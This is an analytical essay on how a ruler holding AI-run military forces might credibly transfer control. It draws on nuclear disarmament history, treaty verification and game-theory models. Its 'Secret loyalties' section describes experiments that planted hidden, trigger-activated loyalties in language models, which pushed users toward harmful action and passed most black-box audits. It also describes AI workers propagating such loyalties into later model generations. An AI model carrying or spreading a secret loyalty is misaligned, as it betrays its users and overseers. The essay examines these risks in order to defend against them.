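The American and Soviet plans each required the other side to take the larger risk first. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, said the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. If the United States then left the talks, it would still have its bombs and would also know where to drop them. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". The Soviet newspaper *Pravda* asked why the United States could go on making bombs during most of the process.

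The sequence Gromyko proposed was no safer for the Americans. They would have destroyed their bombs within three months, while the Soviet Union kept a much larger army in Europe and could have continued its own atomic project in secret. If the Soviet Union had been caught, its own law would have decided the punishment.

Baruch spent much of his effort on the veto, which mattered less than the order of steps. Wallace and others pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the rest would be free to respond as they liked, even by going to war, whatever the Security Council's rules were. No voting rule could make the threat of war more or less believable. The plan effectively ended in December, when ten members of the commission voted for it but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

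### Why the offer failed

Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan faced so many obstacles that a better negotiator could not have saved it. Many American officials wanted to keep the bomb because they had no other way to defend Europe against the Soviet army. They were also too sure of their lead. Bush and the chemist James Conant had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, but one later American war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. A ruler who overestimates his lead may delay a handover until a rival has its own systems and he has much less to offer.

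Stalin committed himself to building a bomb after August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Documents from Stalin's files show that he and his foreign minister followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable, according to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*.

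It is also doubtful that the United States was a willing ruler. Zaidi and Dafoe believe that the consultants sincerely thought their plan would work. But Baruch and his team would accept only a deal that required no substantial American compromise, and by mid-1946 the administration was negotiating for propaganda. The plan's failure therefore doesn't show that a sincere offer would have failed.

Some of the obstacles would have remained even if both the American and Soviet governments had been sincere. Any order of steps would have left one side exposed for a time. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have helped them plan an attack on Soviet plants. A ruler who wants to pass AI systems to an international body should therefore expect both problems.

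The general's position is easier in one respect, because he wants to hand the forces to his own parliament and doesn't need a hostile government to join the arrangement or accept inspectors. But the neighbour may fear parliament's forces just as it feared his, and the handover gives the neighbour no control over them.

Zaidi and Dafoe draw several lessons for AI. Governments may seriously consider radical plans when a technology frightens them enough, but their support can be shallow and brief. Such plans need backing from people who think mainly about national power, and from technical experts who understand politics. Domestic quarrels can also decide the outcome, as when Truman chose Baruch partly to please Congress. Trying to cooperate is also risky, because a government may reveal secrets or lose bargaining power and get nothing in return.

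They also warn against relying too heavily on one episode, and they list ways in which AI differs from atomic energy. Private companies develop most AI, and it is already in use throughout the economy. Progress in AI is harder for other countries to detect than a nuclear test. Extra nuclear weapons add little once a country is sure it can retaliate, but there is no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful. That last difference may be the most important for a handover. Two countries with enough nuclear weapons can tolerate a gap in numbers, but a state that fell slightly behind in AI while changing its government might remain at a disadvantage.

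### Ukraine and Libya

Rulers who are reluctant to disarm can also point to the more recent case of Ukraine. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine was left with about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads and a larger number of short-range ones, together the third-largest arsenal in the world. The short-range weapons went to Russia in 1992. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's independence and borders and not to use force against it, but none of them promised to fight on its behalf. The last warheads left Ukraine in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

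Ukraine had the nuclear warheads on its soil but did not control them, because Moscow held the launch codes. This weakens the argument, which many people make, that Ukraine should have kept them. Its missile engineers might eventually have gained control, but while they tried, Russia might have attacked, and Western countries would probably have isolated a poor new state that badly needed their help. Ukraine also got reactor fuel, money and international acceptance in exchange for the weapons. The case is stronger evidence that security assurances can fail than that Ukraine should have kept the weapons. Russia, one of the countries that gave the assurances, was the one that attacked, and it could veto any action by the Security Council.

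Libya gave up much less. In December 2003 Muammar Gaddafi announced that he would abandon his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and his longer-range missiles. He surrendered uranium enrichment equipment and bomb designs, but he had no bomb and was probably years away from one. Western countries lifted sanctions and restored relations. In 2011 NATO aircraft supported an uprising against him, and rebels killed him that October. North Korea has since cited Libya as a reason to keep its own weapons.

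Gaddafi might well have deterred NATO with working nuclear weapons. But it isn't clear that he would have had any by 2011, and continuing the programme just after the invasion of Iraq might have brought an attack much sooner. NATO intervened because of his response to the uprising, not because he had disarmed. He had secretly kept some chemical weapons, but they did not protect him.

People cite Ukraine and Libya because things went badly for them, but South Africa gave up finished nuclear bombs and nobody invaded it. Unlike Ukraine and Libya, the general has forces that both work and obey him. He would be giving up more protection than either country did, so the cases may understate his risk. But he would not have to disarm his country. If the handover succeeds, parliament will have the same machines and can use them against the same enemies.

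### The United States and China in 2026

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have only recently begun to set up talks about such dangers. The Los Angeles Times reports that their first attempt, in Switzerland in 2024, went badly. The Americans wanted to discuss runaway AI, but the Chinese delegation treated the danger as almost theoretical and turned to American export limits. Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally regard any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Soviet officials had similar suspicions of the Baruch Plan. The two governments nevertheless agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

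The Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing the talks. According to the Los Angeles Times, alarm in both capitals over Mythos revived them in May 2026. After a summit in late September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using President Trump's preferred term for AI, while China's State Council calls it the AI Dialogue.

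The United States and China were still building the channel in November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports on 11 November that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the channel as a direct line for prompt warnings about serious incidents. Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree which ones to pass on.

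None of this limits what either country may build or gives either a share in controlling the other's systems. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, suggested that the September results might be close to the most the relationship can support. He noted that the United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

A warning channel between governments could help during a handover. If command of an automated army changed overnight, a foreign government would want to know quickly whether it was seeing a lawful transfer, a coup or preparations for an attack. So far, though, experts expect the channel to cover accidents, such as an AI system shutting down a hospital by mistake, and cyberattacks.

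## Proving that control has been given up

The neighbour could learn through a warning channel that command of the automated forces is passing to parliament, but not whether the general has really given up control. Parliament may not know either. If they doubt him, he still faces the dangers he hoped to end, because parliament may imprison or kill him as a threat and the neighbour may keep preparing for war. A ruler who has given up control therefore needs evidence that one who had secretly kept it could not produce.

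### What the ruler has to show

Parliament has to confirm that the AI systems it knows about obey it and nobody else. It also has to confirm that no others exist, such as a copy of the model weights on a disk abroad, a data centre missing from the general's list, or a squadron of drones that still accepts his orders. Inspectors can visit and test a known system, but to rule out unknown ones they would have to search everywhere one might be.

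Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that a state can show that it has an AI capability by using it, but may need a great deal of varied evidence to show that it lacks one. For example, it can give a credible account of what one team of engineers does and still be unable to show that no other team exists. The usual remedy is to make the state declare what it has and then look for omissions. It also helps to count something scarce that any secret project would need, such as chips, because a chip that inspectors can account for is not being used in secret.

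A search that finds nothing is more reassuring if it was likely to find a hidden copy. Suppose parliament thinks it 50% likely that the general kept a copy of the weights. If its inspectors would find a hidden copy 80% of the time, finding nothing lowers that probability to about 17%. If they would find it only 20% of the time, the probability falls only to about 44%. In the earlier example where hidden access would let a former ruler take everything, frightened factions would kill him once they thought it just over 30% likely that he had it. Only the thorough search would save him, so a ruler who kept no copy has good reason to help the inspectors.

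### Iraq before 2003

Saddam Hussein's Iraq largely disarmed but failed to convince others that it had. After the Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapons programme and its longer-range missiles under international inspection. Iraq declared some of these weapons. In the summer of 1991, it secretly destroyed much of the rest, with no inspectors present and no reliable records. Inspectors later dug up fragments but could not tell from them how many weapons there had been.

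In 1995 Saddam's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then handed over a large store of documents and admitted that its work on biological weapons had gone further than it had claimed. This admission made its later denials harder to believe. The inspectors left in 1998 and returned in November 2002. Early in 2003 their head, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that Iraq had not accounted for many banned items, though he warned against concluding that they existed. The United States and its allies invaded that March.

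After the invasion, an American-led team under Charles Duelfer searched the country and questioned captured officials. The Duelfer report of 2004 concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. The team found only a small number of old chemical munitions. The report also concluded that Saddam hoped to resume some of this work once sanctions ended.

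According to the report, Saddam worried more about Iran, which he had fought from 1980 to 1988, than about the United States, and wanted the Iranians to think he might still have such weapons. He could not convince Washington that he was disarmed without also telling Tehran. Harack and colleagues write that he also obstructed inspectors because they might learn things about his security apparatus that foreign powers could use to attack him. Duelfer's team reported that several of his own generals were surprised when he told them, shortly before the war, that Iraq had no such weapons. An inspector who had interviewed them earlier might have heard sincere but mistaken hints that some other unit had the weapons.

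Saddam was not a willing ruler, and some American officials wanted to remove him for other reasons, so better proof might not have prevented the invasion. Still, a ruler who wants to disarm can make the same two mistakes. If the general wipes his spare copies of the weights in private, he destroys the evidence he would need to show that he wiped them all. He may also want the neighbour to suspect that the country has something in reserve, even as he tries to convince parliament that he has kept nothing.

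### Secret loyalties

Inspectors in Iraq would have recognised a chemical shell if they had found one, but an AI system with a secret loyalty could pass every test even while running in parliament's own data centre. Replacing the general's systems would not necessarily help either. Forethought describes how the head of an AI company could order AI workers to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him. Those systems would do the same to the generation after them, until an army deployed one. If the general's systems help to build their replacements, parliament would have to check that work too.

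The general also has reason to worry. A staff officer or a foreign government may have planted a loyalty he doesn't know about, and it might take effect on the day his command ends. Even if he is honest, he can promise only that he never ordered one. If parliament later finds a loyalty to the officer, it may still suspect that the general arranged it.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested how easily an outsider could find such a loyalty. They used three versions of the language model Qwen-2.5, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights), each with a hidden loyalty to one politician. In a narrow kind of conversation, the models encouraged the user to take extreme and harmful action that would help the politician. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants. The loyalty appeared about 70% of the time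 in new test conversations of this kind, and at most 2.5% of the time in similar conversations that lacked the trigger.

The auditors could exchange text with the models but not look inside them. They used five techniques, such as asking directly about loyalties or starting an answer for the model to finish, and collected 30 responses per technique from each model. They repeated this with different amounts of prior knowledge. The counts below are totals for the three models.

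| What the auditor knew | Responses that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0 of 450 |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0 of 450 |
| What triggers this loyalty | 0 of 450 |
| Which politician it serves | 21 of 450 (about 5%) |

Petri, an automated tool that audits models through whole conversations, also failed to tell loyal models from ordinary ones when it was not given the politician's name. When it was given both the name and the trigger, it brought out loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three models. But the smallest model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations before anyone had made it loyal. An auditor therefore has to compare the suspect model with a clean one, or check whether the suspect model favours one politician over others. In one check for favouritism, 18% of the middle-sized model's responses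 showed loyalty to the politician it had been made loyal to, and 4% to 8% showed loyalty to each of four others.

Parliament would have an advantage over most auditors because it has an obvious suspect, the general. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of exposing a loyalty to him, sixty attempts would expose it about 95% of the time. But the auditors' attempts were not independent, because they used ten prompts for each technique and tried each prompt three times. In three further versions of the middle-sized model, the same tests revealed the loyalty in only 2 of 450 responses. The model may also be loyal to someone other than the general. Testing 1,000 people against 1,000 possible triggers, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 20 million conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider an exhaustive search impractical even for a fairly modest list.

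Auditors do better when they can see more than a model's answers. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate samples of training examples by how worrying they looked. When one example in eight had been planted to create the loyalty, five of the seven that got the top rating were planted. When only one in 32 had been planted, one of the three top-rated examples was. These numbers are tiny, but a single correct warning could be enough to start an investigation. Lamerton and Roger caution that a more sophisticated attacker might get past this check. The check also works only if parliament has all the training data, and the general would have trouble proving that he has left nothing out.

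An experiment by Marks and colleagues in 2025 supports giving auditors wide access. They trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to identify it. The three teams that could study the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only exchange text with the model, did not. Other researchers have found that simple measurements of a model's internal activity can expose some kinds of hidden behaviour, though nobody knows whether this works on models trained to resist it. Parliament should therefore insist that auditors be able to examine the weights, the training data and the training code, as Forethought recommends.

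Lamerton and Roger's tests show that a model can pass many interviews and still be disloyal. This doesn't mean that secret loyalties are undetectable, since the tested models were far smaller than the best systems of 2026 and the researchers did not try internal measurements. Forethought expects detection to be hardest when an AI system's builders have much better technology than its inspectors, as the general's engineers might.

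### Counting chips and checking their work

Even a perfect audit of the known systems would reveal nothing about hidden ones. The best-developed ideas for finding those come from research on how states could check each other's compliance with treaties on AI. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task into four checks:

- The declared data centres did the work their owner reported.
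- That work followed the rules.
- The same data centres did no other large-scale work.
- There are no undeclared data centres, or scattered collections of chips that could do the work of one.

A cheat will choose the check that is easiest to evade. If three checks each catch 95% of violations and a fourth catches 20%, the scheme catches only about 20% of careful cheats.

Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence. Chips could record their own activity, devices on the cables between chips could examine the data passing through, and sensors could compare a data centre's power use with the work it reports. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. States could use these human sources now, but their value depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. A ruler whose government runs on AI may have very few people around him who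 know it.

The technical methods are less ready. Harack and colleagues judged which kinds of agreements countries could verify today and which they could verify after five years of serious effort.

| Kind of agreement | Today | After five years' effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pool AI resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate the work that data centres do | No | Yes |
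| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The general's drones belong in the bottom row. The ratings are for states that hide their weapons from each other, so they fit the neighbour better than parliament, which will own the drones and can take them apart. The "yes" for data centres is a forecast. Harack and colleagues think engineers could design and install monitoring devices outside the chips in as little as several months, but new features inside the chips would take several years to spread. Baker and colleagues, whose working paper has not had formal peer review, expect cheats to be able to get round the technical methods until researchers solve a long list of problems.

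Both groups concentrate on chips because they are physical objects with few other uses, and companies make them in known quantities. Suppose suppliers' records show that the general bought 100,000 chips and inspectors find 99,500. That would be an excellent result for a treaty, but 500 chips are still missing. Baker and colleagues designed their methods to catch projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and they acknowledge that an advanced AI system might be dangerous even at a smaller scale. The records may also be incomplete if the general had a secret factory.

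A count of chips therefore shows the most computing the general could have kept, but can't prove that he kept none. Whether that limit is low enough depends on what he could do with the chips he might have hidden. With 500 chips against parliament's 99,500, he could not win by running more copies of the AI. But a single hidden copy might be enough if it could exploit a flaw in the drones' software. Over time, better chips and algorithms will make a hidden system easier to run, though parliament's newer systems may become far more capable than it.

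Copies of the model weights are harder to count than chips, because they take up almost no space. Baker and colleagues suggest that the owner could encrypt the weights so that only monitored chips can read them. This would help if the general did it before anyone could make an unprotected copy. If he begins on the day he decides to leave, parliament still has to trust him that no unprotected copies were made in the years before. A ruler who thinks he may one day want to hand over power should therefore start keeping complete records of his chips and copies long before he is ready to leave.

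### Proof and secrecy

An inspection thorough enough to convince people may also reveal things they could misuse, a difficulty the Baruch Plan never overcame. This risk exists even within one country, where parliament is going to own the systems anyway, because an inspector who can read the weights may be able to copy them. Each new inspector therefore adds to the number of people who might have a copy. The problem is harder with the neighbour, because the location of the data centres and the rules by which drones choose targets would help it both judge whether it is safe and plan an attack.

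Computers may be able to check each other's secrets without passing them on. With *confidential computing*, a security feature of some AI chips, two parties can run an agreed program on private data and see only the result. Harack and colleagues combine this with *cryptographic commitments*, which are short codes calculated from a piece of data. The code does not reveal the data, but anyone who later receives the data can check that it is the same. The scheme would work as follows:

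1. While the general's data centres work, they produce a commitment for each job, covering the code and data it used.
2. He later sends the code and data to a neutral data centre that he and the inspectors built together and jointly guard.
3. Computers there check that what he sent matches the commitments.
4. They run the inspectors' tests and release only the results.

The inspectors can keep their test questions secret too, so that the general cannot train a system to pass them. Human inspectors remember whatever they see, but if a program does the inspecting, both sides can read it beforehand and confirm that it stores only what it needs.

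Parts of this already exist. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected one another's code and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation. Harack thinks companies and regulators could use the method widely now, but he warns against assuming that today's confidential computing would protect state secrets from a determined effort by the United States or China. An automated army is the kind of target that would attract such an effort. The neutral data centre and the stronger version of the scheme do not exist yet. Even if they did, they would test only the work that the general's known machines had recorded, because a hidden computer would produce no commitments to check.

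### A promise to give up control later

A ruler may ask for trust before others have anything to inspect. In 2017 the founders of OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, were discussing a for-profit company that could raise the billions of dollars they expected to need. One founder, Elon Musk, was also the laboratory's main early donor. According to a timeline that OpenAI (2024) published during its later dispute with him, Musk demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the post of chief executive.

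Musk had told the others that he did not want to control the artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI, that they hoped to build, but two of his co-founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, did not believe this was enough. In an email that Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* dates to 20 September 2017, they wrote that the proposed structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They added that the negotiation had shown them that "absolute control is extremely important to you". They also offered to give up their own shares and control, and to make themselves easy to dismiss, according to the text in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*.

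By Musk's account, he wanted control only at the start. PC Gamer's *OpenAI claims Elon Musk demanded absolute control and to be CEO* quotes an email in which he asked for the right to appoint four board members but did not expect to use it immediately. He also wrote there that his initial control would change quickly, and he had in mind a board of at least a dozen people. When the talks failed, he told the others either to leave or to commit to the nonprofit. At the 2026 trial he presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission, as Axios reported in *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

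Sam Altman, another co-founder and now OpenAI's chief executive, gave a different account at that trial. He testified that Musk would not sign a contract limiting his control to the early days, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Altman said that when the co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died, Musk replied that perhaps he should pass it to his children. Altman was a defendant and had an obvious interest in this version. Sutskever and Brockman had not fully trusted Altman either, and in the September email they asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation.

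Musk sued OpenAI and its leaders in 2024, accusing them of betraying the nonprofit mission. He asked the court to send $150 billion to a charitable trust and undo the for-profit structure, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed his claims, as OPB reported in *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). So the jurors never considered the main question in the case, whether the co-founders had misused his donations. Even a verdict on that question would not have shown whether his 2017 assurance was sincere.

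The company did not exist when Sutskever and Brockman were negotiating with Musk, so they judged him by how he bargained. This is weak evidence, because someone who means to share control later may still bargain hard to hold it now, perhaps because he distrusts everyone else. A signed limit on his control would have been stronger evidence, though a person with sole control of a very powerful AI might have little to fear from a court. Parliament will be in a similar position if the general asks to keep command for a two-year transition. It can ask him to accept a fixed end date in writing and to let other people hold some of the keys from the first day.

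## Dividing, staging, destroying or entrusting the power

If the general lets other people hold some of the keys from the first day, no one person ever receives all the power, and a dishonest recipient can do less with a share of it. He could go further and split command permanently among several holders, pass it on in small steps, destroy the systems, or give command to an AI system.

### A council that can remove the ruler

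Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, argues that a ruler who needs support should want a council with the power to remove him, though most rulers would see one as a danger. In his model, a leader fights for an island that yields a steady revenue. He needs captains to win the battle, and they will fight only if they expect a share of the revenue. Once he has won, he would rather keep the money, and no outside court can make him pay. His only reason to keep his word is that challengers arrive from time to time, and he will need captains again.

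The promises the ruler can credibly make depend on what the captains do when he cheats one of them. In Myerson's numerical example, the island yields 90 a year and a challenger arrives every five years on average.

| When the ruler cheats one captain | Myerson's term | Largest rival force against which he can recruit anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Only that captain deserts | Absolute monarchy | About 12 captains |
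| All the captains refuse to fight in the next battle | Weak court | About 16 captains |
| The captains remove him at once | Strong court | About 38 captains |

When every contender has a strong court, each recruits 30 captains and promises them 83% of the revenue. By Myerson's formulas, a ruler's position in peacetime is worth 100 to him if he keeps that promise. With a weak court, he could cheat all 30 captains and keep the whole revenue until the next challenger came, which would be worth 360. The captains know this, so they would not join him. If he gives them a strong court, they can depose him the day he cheats and leave him with nothing, so they believe his promise and give him the support he needs to win the island.

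The general's promises to parliament would be easier to believe if a council could dismiss him, but the captains matter because the ruler needs them to fight. The less often he expects to need them, the less he can credibly promise a weak court. If he expects a challenge every five years and has an even chance in each battle, he can credibly promise it less than 40% of the revenue. If he expects one challenge a century, the limit falls to about 8%. A ruler with automated forces may face few challenges and need no captains when one comes, so a council that can only refuse to help him has almost no power over him.

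A strong court could still restrain the general, but it would need a new source of strength. Myerson's captains can depose their leader because each expects the others to desert once they all know that he has cheated. Drones would not desert in this way, so the council's vote would matter only if the systems stopped obeying the general when the council dismissed him, or if its members commanded forces of their own. Supporters used to have their own power, but the general would have to build it into the machines for them, which an ambitious ruler would have no reason to do. The argument therefore still applies to a willing ruler who wants others to believe him, but AI removes the pressure that made unwilling rulers accept such councils.

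A council would not amount to shared rule either. In Myerson's model, the leader makes his agreement with the people who fight for him, not with the island's population. Myerson also considers captains who do without a leader and divide the revenue equally. Since every new member takes a full share, they keep the group small, at 18 instead of 30 in his example. If challenges are rare enough, there can be no such group at all in his model. By analogy, five people who jointly command an automated army would have little reason to admit a sixth. Three of them might also join forces against the other two. The general could require all five to agree to any order, but then one frightened or bribed member could block the country's defence.

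### Giving many people advanced AI

A ruler could also divide command much more widely, giving provinces, companies or even every citizen their own advanced AI. Democracies already depend on a wide division of power, in which workers and soldiers can refuse to serve a would-be tyrant. According to *Against Against Handover*, an essay that defends giving AI systems a part in government, equal ownership of AI probably would not restore this check once machines replace workers and soldiers, because an army has to take orders from someone. Even if every citizen owned a system that earned them a living, a president who commanded the automated forces could stage a coup and then replace the citizens' systems with ones loyal to him.

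Some writers on AI safety think wide sharing would fail even if citizens shared the weapons too. A rifle gives its owner a fixed amount of force, but an advanced AI system might invent new weapons or build a stronger AI system. Holders who began as equals would soon be unequal, and the first to attack or upgrade might overpower the rest. An attacker would need only one weapon that works, so defenders would have to counter every new one, from engineered diseases to miniature drones. Having more holders also makes it more likely that one is reckless or cruel.

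Suppose, with invented numbers, that each holder has a one-in-a-thousand chance of attempting a catastrophic attack in any year. The chance of at least one attempt in a year is then about 1% with ten holders and 63% with a thousand. If defences stopped 99 attempts in 100, the chance of a successful attack with a thousand holders would be about 1%. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how good the defences would be, which nobody knows for weapons that don't exist yet.

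The obvious precaution is to monitor every large computer and every factory that could make weapons. But a government able to see all of them and strong enough to stop any offender could also rule without consent.

One reply is that the argument depends on AI improving quickly. If each generation is only a little better than the last, and control of every generation is widely spread, the many copies of older systems might together stop one newer system. Another is that several institutions could share the monitoring, using encryption to reveal only violations. Weaker holders might also deter a tyrant they could not defeat, because they could inflict heavy losses on him if he tried to oppress them. This last reply is less convincing against an automated army, because losing machines would not turn soldiers' families against the ruler.

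Nobody has worked out these replies in enough detail to show that they would succeed. The case against wide sharing is also speculative, because it depends on how quickly AI improves and whether attack has the advantage over defense. The general might avoid some of the danger by having a few institutions jointly control one set of systems, rather than giving each its own. The institutions would then have no separate arsenals to build up against each other, but a thief who got past the joint controls would control all the systems.

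### Handing over in small steps

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling describes two donors who would each give a million dollars to charity if the other did. Each may be tempted to let the other pay first and then keep his own money. If they break the gifts into many small ones and take turns, neither risks more than one small payment at a time. The general could likewise transfer one squadron of drones at a time and stop if parliament misbehaved.

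The second model of the ruler's calculation gives a limit on the size of each step. There, p and p' are the shares he can secure by force before and after the transfer, d is the cost of a struggle, and D is the weight he gives to next year. He does at least as well by continuing as by stopping if

(1 − D) + D(p' − d) ≥ p − d.

The size of a step is p − p'. Solving for the largest step that satisfies the condition gives

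p − p' = (1 − D)(1 − p + d) / D.

With D = 0.9, p = 0.9 and d = 0.05, the largest step is about 0.017, so the general could let his share fall from 0.900 to 0.883 in the first year, but no further. When p has fallen to 0.5, the largest step is about 0.061.

Handing over power in small steps helps because parliament can compensate the ruler for each one. In the year of a transfer, it can grant him everything he asks, such as the election rules he wants and safety for his staff. That one year has to make up for a weaker position in every later year, which it can do only if the step is small enough that he can still insist on nearly the same terms as before. Later steps can be larger because, as the ruler becomes able to secure less by force, he gains more from a year in which parliament grants him everything.

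If the general took the largest possible step every year, he would need 13 years to bring his share below 0.5 and 18 years to bring it below 0.1. Monthly steps would be no faster, because a month of concessions can offset only about a twelfth as much change. A ruler who cared more about the future would take longer, because a good year now would do little to make up for decades of weakness. With D = 0.97, the handover would take 61 years. Pressure would help more here than with a sudden handover. With D back at 0.9, the general could finish in nine years if he stood to lose 0.5 from a struggle instead of 0.05.

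The model leaves out what the ruler might learn during a staged handover. If a parliament uses its first drones lawfully for five years, he has some evidence about how it will use the rest, and he may then hand over more at a time. But a parliament that intends to betray him also has good reason to behave well until it has more drones than he does.

Staging fails if a single small transfer shifts the balance of power decisively. Suppose the general can still secure a share of 0.6 by force, so that the largest drop he will accept in one step is 0.05. The next transfer due is the password for updating the software in every drone. Once parliament has it, his share falls to 0.1 at once, a drop ten times the limit. He will foresee this and stop before that transfer, however well the earlier ones went. Parliament may foresee it too, and wonder whether he ever meant to finish.

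AI-backed power may have many such points. One side might need only slightly more than half the drones to capture the others overnight. If AI systems can improve AI, a side with a modest share of the data centres might build a decisive lead. An 18-year handover also gives officers and foreign states 18 years to interfere. The earlier work on heirs suggests the middle of a long succession may be its most dangerous part.

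### South Africa's bombs

A ruler who trusts no recipient could destroy the power before he leaves. South Africa is the only country that has built nuclear weapons and then given them all up. By 1989 it had six finished bombs and was working on a seventh. F. W. de Klerk became president that September and soon decided to end the programme. On 26 February 1990, two weeks after he released Nelson Mandela from prison, he gave written orders to dismantle the bombs. South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 as a non-nuclear-weapon state. By that September, workers had taken the bombs apart, melted down the uranium and returned it to storage.

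De Klerk told the public about the bombs only on 24 March 1993, after officials had destroyed the designs and most of the technical records. International inspectors visited the sites, interviewed staff and compared the remaining uranium with the production records, and found no sign that South Africa had kept back any uranium. The country held its first election open to adults of all races in April 1994, and Mandela became president in May.

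In his 1993 speech, De Klerk said the bombs had lost their purpose. Cuba had agreed in 1988 to withdraw its troops from Angola, Namibia was becoming independent, and the Cold War was ending. The bombs had also become an obstacle to better relations with other countries. Many observers suspect that his government gave up the bombs because it did not want a party led by black South Africans to inherit them. Some Western officials also feared that the new rulers might share nuclear material with allies such as Libya. The dates fit both explanations, because regional peace and the prospect of majority rule arrived at almost the same time.

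If the suspicion is right, De Klerk disarmed partly to keep a weapon away from the recipient of power, which is very different from sharing power. The disarmament was still an important precedent. South Africa, like Iraq, dismantled its weapons in secret, but it then cooperated with the inspectors and had records of how much uranium it had produced. It also gave up little that it used, because the government could collect taxes, patrol the streets and run the country without the bombs.

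### Why AI is harder to destroy

Destroying the systems would mainly raise L, the value the general places on control falling to the worst likely holder, because a staff officer who seized power would be less dangerous without automated forces. In an earlier example, K was 60, S was 100 and L was −100, so the general needed an 80% chance of success. If destroying the systems raised L to 0, he would need only 60%. But he might also value a country without the systems less, because it would be poorer and less able to defend itself. If S fell to 80 while K stayed at 60, he would need 75%, and most of the benefit would be lost.

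He would also have trouble completing the destruction. A bomb needs enriched uranium, which takes a large factory years to produce and which inspectors can weigh. Model weights fit on a disk, and engineers will remember how they trained the system. The chips also do ordinary work, so destroying all of them could shut down hospitals and banks. South Africa's scientists also kept their knowledge, but without a store of uranium they would have needed much longer to build a bomb.

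Even if the general's systems were completely destroyed, someone might rebuild them. Schelling argued in 1962 that a country in a disarmed world would still know how to build nuclear weapons, and in a crisis might hurry to do so before its enemies did. Suppose that any of several countries could rebuild the general's systems in a year. If one began and the others noticed after three months and started their own, the first would finish three months ahead. That lead may be harmless if AI improves slowly, but if the finished system can improve itself, three months might be enough to dominate the rest. A person who had secretly kept a copy of the weights would not need a year to rebuild the system.

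Not building the systems avoids some of these problems. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks every other plan he knows of either puts AI in charge or is at least as doomed. He is writing about *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban its development and deployment in the United States, according to Common Dreams. The general's systems already exist, but he could still destroy the most advanced ones and keep weaker ones for defence. He would then have to hope that the neighbour did the same.

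### An AI system as the recipient

An AI system could command the automated forces under published rules, while people continued to make the laws. This would remove many of the dangers of human command. There would be no vacant post for the staff officer to fill, and no president would inherit the forces. The system would have no children to install as successors and no reason to fear prison after leaving office. If it worked as intended, it might apply the same rules for a century.

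*Against Against Handover* defends a wider version of this idea. It rejects the belief that AI should replace humans or override their interests, but defends the separate belief that humans may be better off with *aligned* AI systems, meaning ones that reliably serve human interests, in positions of control. It describes the state as a provider of services such as public order. It argues that people will let robots collect rubbish if robots do it more safely, and that there is no reason in principle to treat legislators or presidents differently.

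The comparison with rubbish collection is incomplete because a town can replace a contractor it dislikes, but a population may not be able to replace a system that commands the army. Whoever can switch off or retrain the system holds much of the power, but if nobody can, a mistake in its design may be permanent. The same difficulty arises with a dead ruler's standing orders.

The general would also have to trust the system before anyone had seen it hold that much power. People can judge a driverless car by its accident rate over millions of journeys, but an AI commander might face only three constitutional crises in a century. Even if it handled all three well, its true failure rate could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. Simulated crises would add evidence only if the system behaved in them as it would with real weapons. Whoever trained it might also have given it a secret loyalty,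 which auditors might not find.

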